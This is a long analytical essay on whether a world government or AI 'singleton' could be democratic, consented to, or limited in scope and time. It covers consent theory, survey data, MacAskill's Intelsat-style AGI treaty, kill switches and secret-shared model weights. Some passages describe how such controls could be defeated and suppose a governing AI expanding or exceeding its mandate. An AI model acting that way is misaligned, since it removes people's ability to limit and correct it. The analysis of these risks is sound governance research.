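Dahl doubted that any international body could be democratic, because an ordinary citizen would have almost no chance to take part in a world government's decisions. But he and Edward Tufte had also pointed out that citizens may reasonably give up some influence to belong to a state that can get more done. A citizen of Tuvalu, for example, has far more say in her own parliament than she would have in a world parliament, but her own parliament can't stop the sea from rising.

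*Is global democracy possible?* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2011) looked for conditions that a country must meet to become democratic but that the world as a whole could not meet. It found that countries have become democracies despite being poor, very unequal, culturally mixed or huge. India is or has been poor, culturally mixed and huge, though not unusually unequal in income, and its census recorded 114 languages. Andrew Rose's study of more than 200 countries between 1960 and 2000 found that larger countries did better on several measures of democracy. Poverty seems to make democracies less likely to last, though it doesn't stop them from forming.

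The only condition Koenig-Archibugi considers necessary for global democracy is enough central power to protect people's rights and carry out collective decisions. This may not require a monopoly of force, which the early US federal government didn't have. He concludes that global democracy may be unlikely but isn't impossible.

In his 2024 book, he examines whether a world democracy would last. He uses a machine-learning method called lasso, which selects the most useful variables, to predict how long democracy survives in a country from its geography, economy, culture and society. The data cover most countries over 120 years. He then applies the model to a hypothetical country with the characteristics of the whole world. He concludes from this and other evidence that a world republic is realistic enough to deserve serious consideration.

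This is better evidence than an analogy with Germany in 1933, but every country in the data had neighbours, and every government relied on human soldiers. The model can't show what happens to a democracy when both conditions disappear.

Public opinion may be less of an obstacle to a world government than people assume. Ghassim and Pauli surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries for *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* International majorities rejected a world government only when the proposal gave no details and the analysis gave every country equal weight.

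### The 24-country survey

Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* raises the concern that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian than a coalition of democracies. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the military. The figure was 31% in the countries the note considers most likely to join a multilateral AGI project: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

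The original survey dates from spring 2023. Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31% across 24 countries, ranging from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. It doesn't mention 64%, and Forethought doesn't explain how it calculated that number.

Forethought probably weighted the countries by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so it alone would contribute about 35 percentage points. The 31% for the eight likely members is also plausible, since The Independent reports 32% for the United States and 37% for the United Kingdom. Pew's median for all 24 countries is also 31%, which seems to be a coincidence.

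Weighting by population makes sense for predicting how a world electorate might vote. But the survey didn't include China, so even the weighted figure is weak evidence about the world as a whole.

The question wording matters more than the weighting. Pew asked about a leader who could make decisions "without interference from parliament or the courts" and, separately, about military rule. It counted everyone who called at least one of these systems good, whether or not they preferred it to democracy. Pew Research Center's *Representative democracy remains a popular ideal* (2024) found that solid majorities in all 24 countries also considered representative democracy a good way to govern. In India, if 85% liked at least one authoritarian system and more than half liked representative democracy, at least 35% must have liked both.

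Pew also asked people how to improve democracy in their country. Very few suggested replacing it with a nondemocratic system, and the share reached 1% only in Greece, Israel and Spain. Many people seem frustrated with their politicians without wanting to abolish elections. Across the 24 countries, a median of 74% said elected officials don't care what people like them think.

The survey is still somewhat concerning, because people who like the idea of a leader free from the courts may not defend the courts when a leader attacks them. But it is weak evidence for limiting power to eight countries, because nearly a third of people there gave the same answer. Forethought also argues that representing eight billion people instead of hundreds of millions adds little moral diversity, compared with the step from one ruler to a hundred million voters. Even if that is right, the argument doesn't work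 for accountability, because an Indian excluded from the vote would have no say in dismissing the government, however many Americans could vote.

### Can a singleton divide its own power?

Suppose a world president loses an election and refuses to leave, and a court orders her removal. The court needs an armed force that will obey it. That force needs computing power the president can't switch off, and its commanders need to learn the election result from a source she doesn't control. If her office controls the weapons, the data centres and the news, she can ignore the court and the constitution. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose checks and balances among people, the state, companies and AI systems, but they acknowledge that these checks presuppose a structure of government that can distribute power.

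A singleton could have such a structure in principle. Koenig-Archibugi quotes Kant's remark that in a world republic no single state would have enough forces to fight the whole. No one person would have to command all the forces. Three councils could each have their own electorate, AI supplier and data centres, and control a third of the world's armed machines. Any two could remove the third if it broke the law, and all three together could defeat anyone else. They would still be a single agency as long as they settled their disputes by a common procedure.

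This arrangement works only if any two councils are reliably stronger than the third. If a slightly better AI model could disable everyone else's weapons within an hour, a council with a brief lead could defeat both of the others. The councils might also conspire against the public or fight among themselves, as the American states did in 1861.

Governments could test part of this before a world state existed. Davidson and colleagues recommend red-team exercises, in which people playing attackers try to give an AI system a secret loyalty or gain access to a model without safeguards. A government could run the same exercise on its military AI and give the attackers all of a president's passwords and legal powers. If the attackers usually succeeded, a world republic's voters could not count on being able to remove its rulers. If independent auditors usually stopped them, even when the attackers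 had somewhat better AI, there would be good reason to think that separate bodies could hold a singleton's rulers to account.

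## Whether the world's people could consent to a single authority

A world republic might rule people who had never agreed to join it, even if its voters could dismiss its president. Philosophers recognise several kinds of consent, but the kinds that would be easiest to obtain from eight billion people provide the weakest justification for a singleton's rule.

### Express consent and majority votes

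In the *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke argues that political authority requires consent because people are naturally free and equal. He holds that any number of people may form a political community, since those who don't join keep the liberty they had before and so are not injured.

A singleton could not leave outsiders alone in this way, because a country that kept its own army and data centres might threaten the singleton's supremacy. Even if 99.9% of the world's people agreed to join, about eight million would have refused. On Locke's theory, the new authority could defend itself if they attacked, but it could not tax them or make their laws.

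A majority vote doesn't solve the problem. Locke accepts that the majority decides for a community, because a community has to act as one and some members will always be ill, busy or opposed. But the majority's right to decide comes from an earlier agreement in which every member accepted majority rule. If 60% of voters in a world referendum approved a world republic, the other 40% would be bound only if they had already agreed to let a world majority decide.

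Supporters of democracy who reject Locke's theory have a related difficulty. They think a fair vote binds the losers, but someone must first decide who votes together. If Indians and Americans vote in one electorate, there are more than four Indian votes for every American one. If each country votes separately, either can refuse. Another vote can't settle which method is right, because someone would have to choose the electorate for that vote too.

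In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume doubts that even the most admired cases of popular choice involved much consent. In England's revolution of 1688, he says, a majority of seven hundred people changed the succession for nearly ten million. In democratic Athens, once we count women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of those who had to obey a law had voted for it. Hume calls consent the best foundation a government can have, but thinks it has almost never existed. A world referendum with a secret ballot would be a great improvement on both the English and Athenian cases.

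Simmons (1979) explains in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* that consent theorists also require an intentional act by someone who clearly understands its significance. Few voters could claim to understand what they were accepting if the order might last a million years. Locke treats express consent as permanent, so someone who has given it can't return to natural liberty unless the government dissolves or expels them.

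Even a unanimous vote would not legitimise every kind of ruler. Locke denies that people can subject themselves to another's arbitrary power. Simmons thinks such limits fit badly with consent theory, which is supposed to respect people's own decisions, and he knows of no good argument for rights that nobody can give up. But he notes that Locke gives a different reason for the limit, which is that people have no right to destroy their own lives as they please and so cannot give that right to a ruler.

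### Tacit consent and the man on the ship

Almost nobody has expressly consented to the state they live in, so Locke also allows for tacit consent. Anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws while doing so. Landowners who have given only this kind of consent can end the obligation by giving up the land. They may then join another commonwealth or found a new one in some empty part of the world, but they could do neither under a singleton.

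Hume argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country, so staying there does not show that he consents to its government. In Hume's comparison, a man carried aboard a ship while asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he would drown if he jumped. That man could at least hope to get off at a port, but people under a singleton would have nowhere to go outside its authority.

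Some philosophers still defend tacit consent. Puryear (2019), in *Consent by Residence*, argues that people stay voluntarily if they want to stay, even if they can't leave. He borrows Locke's example of a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to see and is glad to remain. Puryear thinks most Americans resemble this man, and he guesses that fewer than 10% would prefer to leave but can't. If he is right, a singleton might have the tacit consent of most of its subjects even though none could leave.

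But this argument counts too many people as consenting, because Puryear asks whether they want to stay in the territory, not whether they accept its government. If his test applied to the whole Earth, anyone who would rather live here than in space would have consented to whoever ruled the planet, including a conqueror who left them reasonably content. A woman who stays in France when she could move to Belgium may reveal something about her view of French government, but her wish to stay on Earth doesn't show who she thinks should govern it.

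Puryear accepts two further conditions that a singleton might not meet. First, people must be able to know that staying counts as consent. He argues that they know they submit to foreign laws when they travel, and should draw the same conclusion about staying at home. Nobody would enter a singleton from outside, so its subjects would have no such experience of submitting to its highest authority. Second, people's wish to stay must not come from brainwashing or other manipulation that bypasses their reason. He thinks few people in today's democracies are manipulated in this way, but a ruler with advanced AI might do it to everyone.

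Puryear quotes a more careful version of the objection from Simmons's later work. People may freely accept an arrangement when they have no alternative, but if they consent *only* because they have none, their consent typically doesn't bind them, especially if others removed the alternatives to get it. A power that disarmed every other state and then asked for everyone's agreement would have removed the alternatives to get their consent.

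### Treaties and hypothetical agreements

It would be much easier to get 193 governments to agree than eight billion individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early plan of this kind. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form an irrevocable alliance with a permanent congress to settle their disputes. If any member broke the treaty or ignored the congress, the others would attack it together. Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational but didn't expect the princes to agree to it. He wrote that only a revolution could establish such a federation, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages.

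Saint-Pierre's princes would also have been agreeing on behalf of their subjects. Simmons points out that one person's consent can bind another only if the other has authorised it. Voters who authorise a government to sign trade treaties haven't necessarily authorised it to end their country's independence permanently, and a dictator's subjects haven't authorised anything. Anacharsis Cloots, a radical of Kant's time, wanted to replace states with a universal republic of individuals, which would again have required everyone's consent. A reasonable compromise would be a treaty that took effect in each country only after its voters had approved it. This would still bind the losing side in each country, but through a vote among people who mostly accept that they belong to the same political community.

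Other contract theorists ask what people *would* agree to. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) describes the social-contract tradition as an approach to justification based on the idea of rational agreement, and focuses on versions that don't need anyone's actual consent. People who understood the dangers of a race to superintelligence, and didn't know which country they would live in, might well choose a common authority.

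If people would rationally agree to a single world authority, that would be a good reason to create one, but it would not give a particular ruler the right to rule. Dietrich (2014) argues from a Lockean perspective in *Consent as the Foundation of Political Authority* that people's interest in having a state doesn't justify the exercise of governmental power. Simmons says that under consent theory, even someone born into a perfect state remains free not to become a member. Hypothetical agreement may also fail to select one ruler, since rational people might accept either a world republic or a council of great powers. It is more useful for ruling out claims to authority. If no reasonable person would accept a constitution that gave one family permanent control, that counts strongly against the family's claim.

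Hume thinks a government can be legitimate without consent. He argues that we must keep promises because society would collapse if people didn't, and that we must obey governments for the same reason, so saying that we promised to obey adds nothing. This is persuasive for ordinary governments. But people have lived for thousands of years without a world government, so Hume's argument would support one only if new technology had made it just as necessary.

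### Agreeing for fear of being left behind

Suppose a country three months from superintelligence offers the others a treaty. Those that sign now will get seats in a world parliament, while any that refuse will have to deal with the leading country alone once it can disarm them. Nearly all would probably sign, but few people would call this free consent.

Puryear says that a person who climbs a tree to escape a flood acts under duress, so her choice is not voluntary enough to count as consent. If he is right, the argument that humanity must unite to survive undermines any agreement based on it, because the more convincing the argument is, the less voluntary the agreement would be.

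This seems too strict. A patient can consent to an operation that is her only hope of survival, partly because the surgeon didn't cause her illness and isn't exploiting it. Puryear describes a different case, in which someone offers to save a person's life if she takes part in his crimes. This rescuer uses her lack of options to make her do something she doesn't want to do.

By this standard, countries could freely create an authority to control engineered plagues that none of them had made, but could not freely accept terms from a power that was itself the threat. An AI race would fall in between, since the leading country might sincerely fear its rivals' AI while being what those rivals feared most. The other countries would have a freer choice if the leader made its offer before anyone had a decisive lead, and if those that refused could still trade and buy medicine.

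### People not yet born

Locke held that a father can't bind his children by any contract, because they become as free as he is when they reach adulthood. Hume saw that this was a problem for a lasting government. He argued that if one generation died before the next appeared, as with silkworms and butterflies, each could choose its own constitution. But because people are born and die every hour, he thought newcomers had to accept most of the existing constitution.

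Every constitution governs people who had no part in adopting it. They can usually amend it, leave the country or, as a last resort, rebel, but a singleton that used AI to entrench itself might prevent all three. If births continued at about 130 million a year, a singleton that lasted a million years would rule some 130 trillion people born after its founding, or about 16,000 for each person alive at the time of the vote.

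A defender of a singleton can reply that future people haven't consented to a divided world either, and that a war of extinction would leave them no choices at all. This is a good answer to the objection that no singleton can be legitimate because future people can't consent to it. But it doesn't justify making the order permanent. A singleton could prevent extinction and still let each generation rewrite its constitution or dissolve it, so founders who denied later generations that power would need another reason.

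### Peoples left out of earlier plans

Many people have reason to distrust plans for uniting the world, because earlier ones treated them as subjects. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the peace projects of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries as Eurocentric. They did not recognise other peoples as equals, and they obscured the injustices European states and companies were committing overseas. Kant criticised colonial conquest but also believed in a hierarchy of races. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a "New Republic" dominated by Britain and America. He rejected racial theories, yet his world state was meant to civilise others.

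Postcolonial critics object to a global state that they think is already emerging from market globalisation and from an economy that still ranks people by race and sex. The history of the United Nations gives their suspicion some support. Only four of its 51 founding members were African, because European powers ruled most of the continent. Dozens of African countries joined later, after the permanent Security Council seats had gone to others.

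A singleton designed by the countries that lead in AI could repeat this pattern even if it gave everyone a vote afterwards, since latecomers could change only what the founders had left open to change. The objection therefore concerns who writes the terms as well as who approves them. It doesn't apply to every world authority, since former colonies might gain power from one if they helped draft its constitution as equals.

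### Can later acceptance cure a wrongful founding?

If a wrongful founding disqualified a government forever, hardly any would be legitimate now, since almost all began in violence. Hume compares governments to land titles, which all rest on fraud or injustice if we trace them back far enough. People obey a conqueror at first out of fear. In time they come to see his family as their lawful rulers, because they think it has held the throne long enough to have a right to it.

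Simmons agrees that a government doesn't need a proper founding. He thinks it would be foolish to call a perfect government illegitimate merely because it hadn't begun with a contract. But on the consent theory, a conqueror's successors would gain authority only over people who later gave their own free consent, however much time had passed.

Hume argues that obedience is poor evidence of consent. He imagines a usurper who keeps such strict discipline for ten or a dozen years that nobody murmurs, though the people still detest what he did and have not consented to his rule. Elsewhere he observes that a usurper's own followers may all want him gone, but none dares to act without knowing what the others think. A singleton that read everyone's messages could keep its subjects too unsure of one another to act indefinitely.

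A vote to ratify a singleton's rule would count as consent only if people could campaign against it, someone independent counted the ballots, and a "no" would end that rule. Locke would say that a "yes" gave the ruler authority over those who voted for it, while many democrats would say that it bound everyone. Either way, the vote would not make the original conquest rightful or cancel what the conqueror owed to its victims. If people expected ratification to excuse everything, a future conqueror would have a reason to seize power first and seek consent afterwards.

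### What people say they would accept

The survey by Ghassim and Pauli is the best evidence on whether people would agree to a world government. It was conducted between 2018 and 2021 in countries with a combined 54% of the world's population. Each respondent considered one randomly assigned version of world government and answered on a six-point scale with no neutral option. The table shows the share who supported each version, first with countries counted equally and then weighted by population.

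| Version of world government | Countries weighted equally | Weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details given | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Deals with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace | 66% | 69% |
| Deals with global issues such as COVID-19 | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic, and deals with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace | 69% | 72% |
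| Democratic, and deals with global issues such as COVID-19 | 72% | 74% |

A majority in every country surveyed except the United States supported a democratic world government that dealt with climate change, poverty and peace. Support was between 75% and 82% in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary, and 56% in Russia. In the United States, 55% opposed this version and 70% opposed a world government when given no details. Nearly a third of the American sample skipped the question, a far higher rate than in most other countries.

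People in poorer, weaker, less free and more populous countries were generally more favourable to a world government. This complicates the postcolonial objection, because many people in formerly colonised countries seem to want one if it is democratic. Ghassim and Pauli suggest they may hope it would reduce inequalities of power. They would not have that hope for a government that the leading AI powers designed for themselves.

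These results show that majorities can like the idea, but they don't amount to consent. The detailed versions left national governments in control of every issue that wasn't global, and none involved giving up national armies or accepting an authority that nobody could defeat. Much of the support was also mild. With countries weighted by population, 28% "somewhat" supported the democratic version that dealt with climate change, poverty and peace, and 19% strongly supported it. If the whole world shared these views, more than two billion people would be opposed.

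People can support a new authority, such as a world parliament, without thinking that the present system is illegitimate. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* surveyed around 42,000 people in 17 countries and found that most did not regard global governance as highly undemocratic.

Some people want public agreement before anyone builds the technology that could create a singleton. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed it. Rost also reports that some researchers go further, arguing that building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent would be an impermissible imposition.

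The signatories are about one in 60,000 of the world's people, so the statement can't show what humanity wants. Its demand is still reasonable, since a developer's decision could affect everyone. But requiring unanimous consent would give each person a veto, and requiring strong public support leaves open how much is enough and who measures it. Enforcing the ban everywhere might also take a powerful world authority that nobody had yet consented to.

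### What governments accept

Governments have shown much less interest in a common authority over AI. At the United Nations in September 2025, the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. It has been more willing to deal directly with China. Axios reported that the two countries agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence after a summit in September 2026, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents.

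President Trump and President Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed, but gave no details. In its account of the talks, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

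On 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Governments could sign it without accepting any authority above themselves.

These are steps towards cooperation between states, and none of them amounts to consent to a singleton. Agreement on "human control" also doesn't specify which humans would be in control, which a treaty to create a world authority would have to settle. The strongest opposition comes from the United States, whose agreement would matter most. Both its government and most Americans in the survey are against it.

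### Shares in place of votes

If people can't agree on a common ruler, they might still share in what AI produces. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, while the host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. He offers this proposal without great confidence, for the period before full superintelligence. He thinks it could be adopted quickly because it relies on existing property law, and that rivals with a stake in the leading project would have less reason to race against or sabotage it.

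Bostrom compares open investment in an AGI project with ownership by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the US. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had equal stakes and nobody else had any, the coefficient would be about 0.96. For share ownership worldwide it is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal. Taxes on the profits could spread the benefits further.

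But people could have a share of the profits without having an equal share of control. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each and some founders' shares carry 1,000. If these founders' shares made up 1% of the total and the rest were ordinary, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely too. Even with one vote per share, though, a rich investor could outvote a whole village. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but says they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could also buy shares for them.

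That may be a good argument for choosing open investment over a national project, but it doesn't show that anyone has consented to be ruled. Buying a share means agreeing to the company's rules, and people who can't afford one haven't agreed even to those. Giving everyone free shares wouldn't change this, because people can accept money from a powerful company without granting it authority over them. Bostrom observes that in the most optimistic scenarios, a single owner who gave away 0.1% of their fortune could provide every living person with ten solar systems. The recipients would be extremely rich but would still depend on the owner's generosity.

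Shared benefits could still make real consent easier to obtain. A country with a secure income from AI could refuse a bad treaty, whereas one facing ruin would have to sign whatever the leader offered. This would work only if the country kept its income whether or not it joined a world government.

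## Whether a limited or temporary mandate would hold

People might agree more readily to a world authority with only a few powers or a fixed end date. They would have less need for a way out, and the founders' choices would not bind their children. But someone would have to hold the authority to its limits, even if it was stronger than everyone else.

### The smallest singleton

The unobtrusive machine that Bostrom imagines would have about as limited a role as a singleton could have. It might only stop anyone from building a doomsday weapon or conquering a neighbour. Countries would still have their own parliaments, taxes and disputes.

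To count as a singleton, a world order with a limited mandate would still need far more power than it used, so the mandate would restrict how it used its power without reducing that power. On Pettit's account, this would still be domination. A follower of Raz would worry less, because few people have a reason to decide for themselves how to prevent wars and plagues.

A limited mandate could expand even if the AI holding it did not seek the staff, salaries and status that partly motivate officials to enlarge their departments. Each expansion could be a faithful reading of the original instruction. To prevent engineered plagues, the AI would have to monitor the laboratories that could make them, then the companies that sell DNA to order, then the software that designs the sequences, and eventually anyone with a good computer.

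### Limits on scope and time

The usual way to limit an authority's mandate is to list its powers and leave everything else to others. A world authority's list might include inspecting data centres and destroying illegal weapons, but not running schools or taxing incomes. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the authority would also leave listed matters to lower levels of government whenever they could handle them adequately. An expiry date goes further by ending the authority's power altogether unless those entitled to renew it do so.

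Subsidiarity would be a weak limit on a superintelligence that did nearly everything better. Rost thinks the principle would constrain it at all only because communities also have a reason to govern themselves even when someone else would do it better.

Rost also explains how the mandate could grow without a power grab. If the machine succeeded at one task, legislatures might vote to give it another. Every vote would be democratic, but the legislatures could end up with little left to decide. In a pandemic or a financial collapse, the machine might exceed its mandate, and the people it saved would probably approve afterwards. Many problems also have no clear boundaries, so a machine responsible for preventing famine would have reasons to intervene in trade, water and migration. Rost's remedies are a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules agreed in advance, and independent judges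 to settle where the mandate ends. All of them would have to work at once, even though the machine could often show that exceeding its mandate would help.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) sets out an unusually concrete plan for a temporary mandate. It includes a plain-English treaty for an international project that would build AGI and eventually superintelligence. He calls it a work in progress and is sure that many of the details are wrong. The project could become a world government, though it would not officially be one.

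MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, the international organisation that created the first global communications satellite system. He suggests nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of advanced chips. He leaves out Taiwan, which makes many of those chips, to make China more likely to join later.

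Members would need the project's approval to train any AI model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Non-member countries that kept to the same limit would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would cut off all other non-members from AI-related trade. MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, perhaps for a few months at a time, without a rival overtaking it.

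He also wants its constitution to be temporary. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains that designing a good government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with help from AI. The draft treaty requires members to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, so a dispute could delay the start of the five years but not the 2045 deadline.

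The draft limits the project's duration more clearly than its scope. One of its aims is "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology", and almost any powerful use of AI could destabilise something. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. The draft therefore gives more detail about when allies can restrain the United States than about what the project may do to everyone else.

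### Who could decide and who could block

Votes would depend on shares in the project. The United States would have 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote.

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits its constitution must contain, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and whether to amend the treaty.

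The nine founders have about 770 million people, or roughly 9% of the world's population. The table shows what each group could do if countries bought all the equity on sale and could vote with all their shares.

| Group | Share of world population | Share of votes | Ordinary decisions | Major decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 52% | Can pass them alone | Can block them |
| Other eight founders | 5% | 15% | Can't pass or block them | Can block them, since any four founders are enough |
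| All nine founders together | 9% | 67% | Can pass them | Can pass them |
| All other countries | 91% | 33% | Can't pass or block them | Can't pass or block them |

The United States could settle any ordinary question even if every other country objected. It would need allies to make a major decision, and the four least populous founders (New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada) could together block one, although they have only about 1% of the world's people. The countries outside the founding group have 91% of the world's people but would fall just short of the third of the votes needed to block one. India would receive about 1% of the equity without buying any, while the United States, with less than a quarter of India's population, would have 52%.

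The balance could be even more uneven at first, because the project would sell the 23% in stages. If unsold and non-voting shares didn't count towards the total, the United States would begin with 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. Only the rule about founders would then restrain it on major decisions. MacAskill includes that rule in his main proposal, but the treaty text in his appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. This looks like an oversight, but under that text the United States could amend the treaty on its own at the start.

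MacAskill acknowledges that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. He defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get some international control over AGI, since the most likely alternative is American control with no such limits. That may give Canada a good reason to sign, but it gives Nigeria less reason to think the project has any right to rule Nigerians.

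The voting rules also weaken the deadline. Because amending the treaty is a major decision, the nine founders could postpone the deadline from 2045 to 2145 without any other country's agreement.

### Kill switches and divided keys

Voting rights would mean little if the United States took over the data centres after they had produced AGI. MacAskill therefore wants half of the project's computing power to be in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding countries could use. In a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he admits that the United States might not accept this and adds a milder alternative from Lukas Finnveden, in which each founding country owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement.

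The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the agreement of six. MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing, which can divide the encryption key. Suppose the key is a number, *s*. The project chooses a curve with random coefficients:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

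It gives the first founder the value of *f*(1), the second the value of *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six of these points determine the whole curve, including *f*(0), which is the key. Five points are consistent with every possible key, so five founders who pooled their values would learn nothing about the key. In practice, computers do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes the secrecy exact.

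The mathematics is sound, but the key protects a model's weights only while they are encrypted. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computer could then try to copy them. Specialised hardware might make this harder, but the owner of the building that houses it would have plenty of time to attack it.

Kill switches have similar problems. Soldiers who seized a data centre could disconnect its switch, unless it worked before they could reach it. If the other founders destroyed every chip outside the United States, the United States would still have half the chips. If better methods were doubling what each chip could do every three months, that loss would set the United States back by about three months, which might not deter it.

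These safeguards protect the founders from one another, especially from the United States. No outside country would hold a kill switch or a piece of the key, so the safeguards would do nothing to stop all nine from agreeing to stay in charge.

### How Intelsat's interim terms ended

The history of Intelsat gives some reason for optimism, because its strongest member gave up control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began in 1964 with about 60% of the votes, and that the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5%, however many countries joined. For important decisions, it also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members, which required some European support. If members had not agreed after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, exactly the combined share of Canada, Australia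 and Japan.

European governments accepted these terms partly because the United States promised to negotiate new ones later. The new terms, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, a company the US government had set up.

But the original agreement, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), had no real expiry date. The parties had to consider a report on permanent arrangements at a conference and "seek to ensure" that these began by 1 January 1970, but the interim terms would stay in force until others replaced them. The negotiations ran three years late, and the interim terms continued. If the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority.

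The United States had other reasons to compromise. Everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position in later negotiations. The system also needed ground stations in other countries, and any member could leave on three months' notice. American negotiators had tried to make the interim period as long as possible, but they didn't expect to dominate satellites forever.

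With AGI, the lead might grow instead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to trade future influence for early control. The United States now depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, which gives its allies some bargaining power, but that dependence could end once it owned enough chips to build AGI. MacAskill's deadline might therefore arrive when the allies had the least bargaining power. His draft also doesn't specify what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did, the country that benefited most from them could keep them in place by refusing to agree to anything else.

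### Rome's temporary dictators

The Roman Republic gave people great power for a short time and usually got it back. In an emergency, one of the two consuls, Rome's highest elected officials, would appoint a dictator to deal with a particular problem. He had to step down when the task was done or after six months, whichever came first. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and none of these dictators seized control of the state.

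Many Roman dictators resigned early. Cincinnatus left after 15 days in 458 BC. Solving a crisis quickly was better for a politician's reputation than staying until the last day. Some dictators also respected the limits on their task. Manius Valerius, appointed in 494 BC to deal with a military threat, told the Senate that he couldn't use the office to settle a domestic conflict, and resigned.

Devereaux thinks the system worked mainly because a dictator lacked the means to stay in power. The other officials kept their posts. He couldn't make laws by himself, and the tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens, were outside his control. His soldiers were citizens who would have had to help abolish their own voting rights, and six months was too short to make them loyal to him instead of to Rome.

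The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. When Sulla revived the title in 82 BC, he had already taken Rome with an army that had served under him for years. While his soldiers were killing his opponents, an assembly made him dictator with no time limit, power to make laws by decree, and immunity from the tribunes. He later resigned, and Vervaet (2018), in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship*, says that judgements of him depend partly on whether he stayed in office longer than six months. But Sulla had shown that a general with a loyal army could become dictator without a time limit. Julius Caesar, whose army was also loyal to him after years in Gaul, repeatedly renewed his dictatorship from 49 BC and made it perpetual in 44 BC, soon before senators killed him.

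Devereaux concludes, "It is the guardrails, not the office, that matter." Sulla and Caesar took power with armies they had commanded before they became dictators, so a stricter six-month rule would not have stopped them. This is worrying for an AGI project because a Roman general needed years to win his troops' loyalty, while an AI army could be loyal to its commander from the day it was switched on. A short term of office would then give much less protection.

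### How officials and governments outgrow their limits

Modern presidents also try to outstay their terms, usually by legal means. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* examined 234 incumbents in 106 countries since 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their permitted time tried to stay, or about half excluding the strongest democracies. None ignored the constitution outright. Two-thirds of the attempts involved amending it, and others relied on friendly judges, a new constitution, delayed elections or an obedient successor.

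About two-thirds of those who tried succeeded, so roughly 22% of term limits failed when they came due. A world authority with the same, independent chance of failing at each handover would complete five in a row only about 28% of the time. Presidents aren't a close match for an international project, in which several governments would have to agree to stay on. But the figures suggest that the founders' power to amend the treaty is a serious weakness, because leaders most often evade term limits by amendment.

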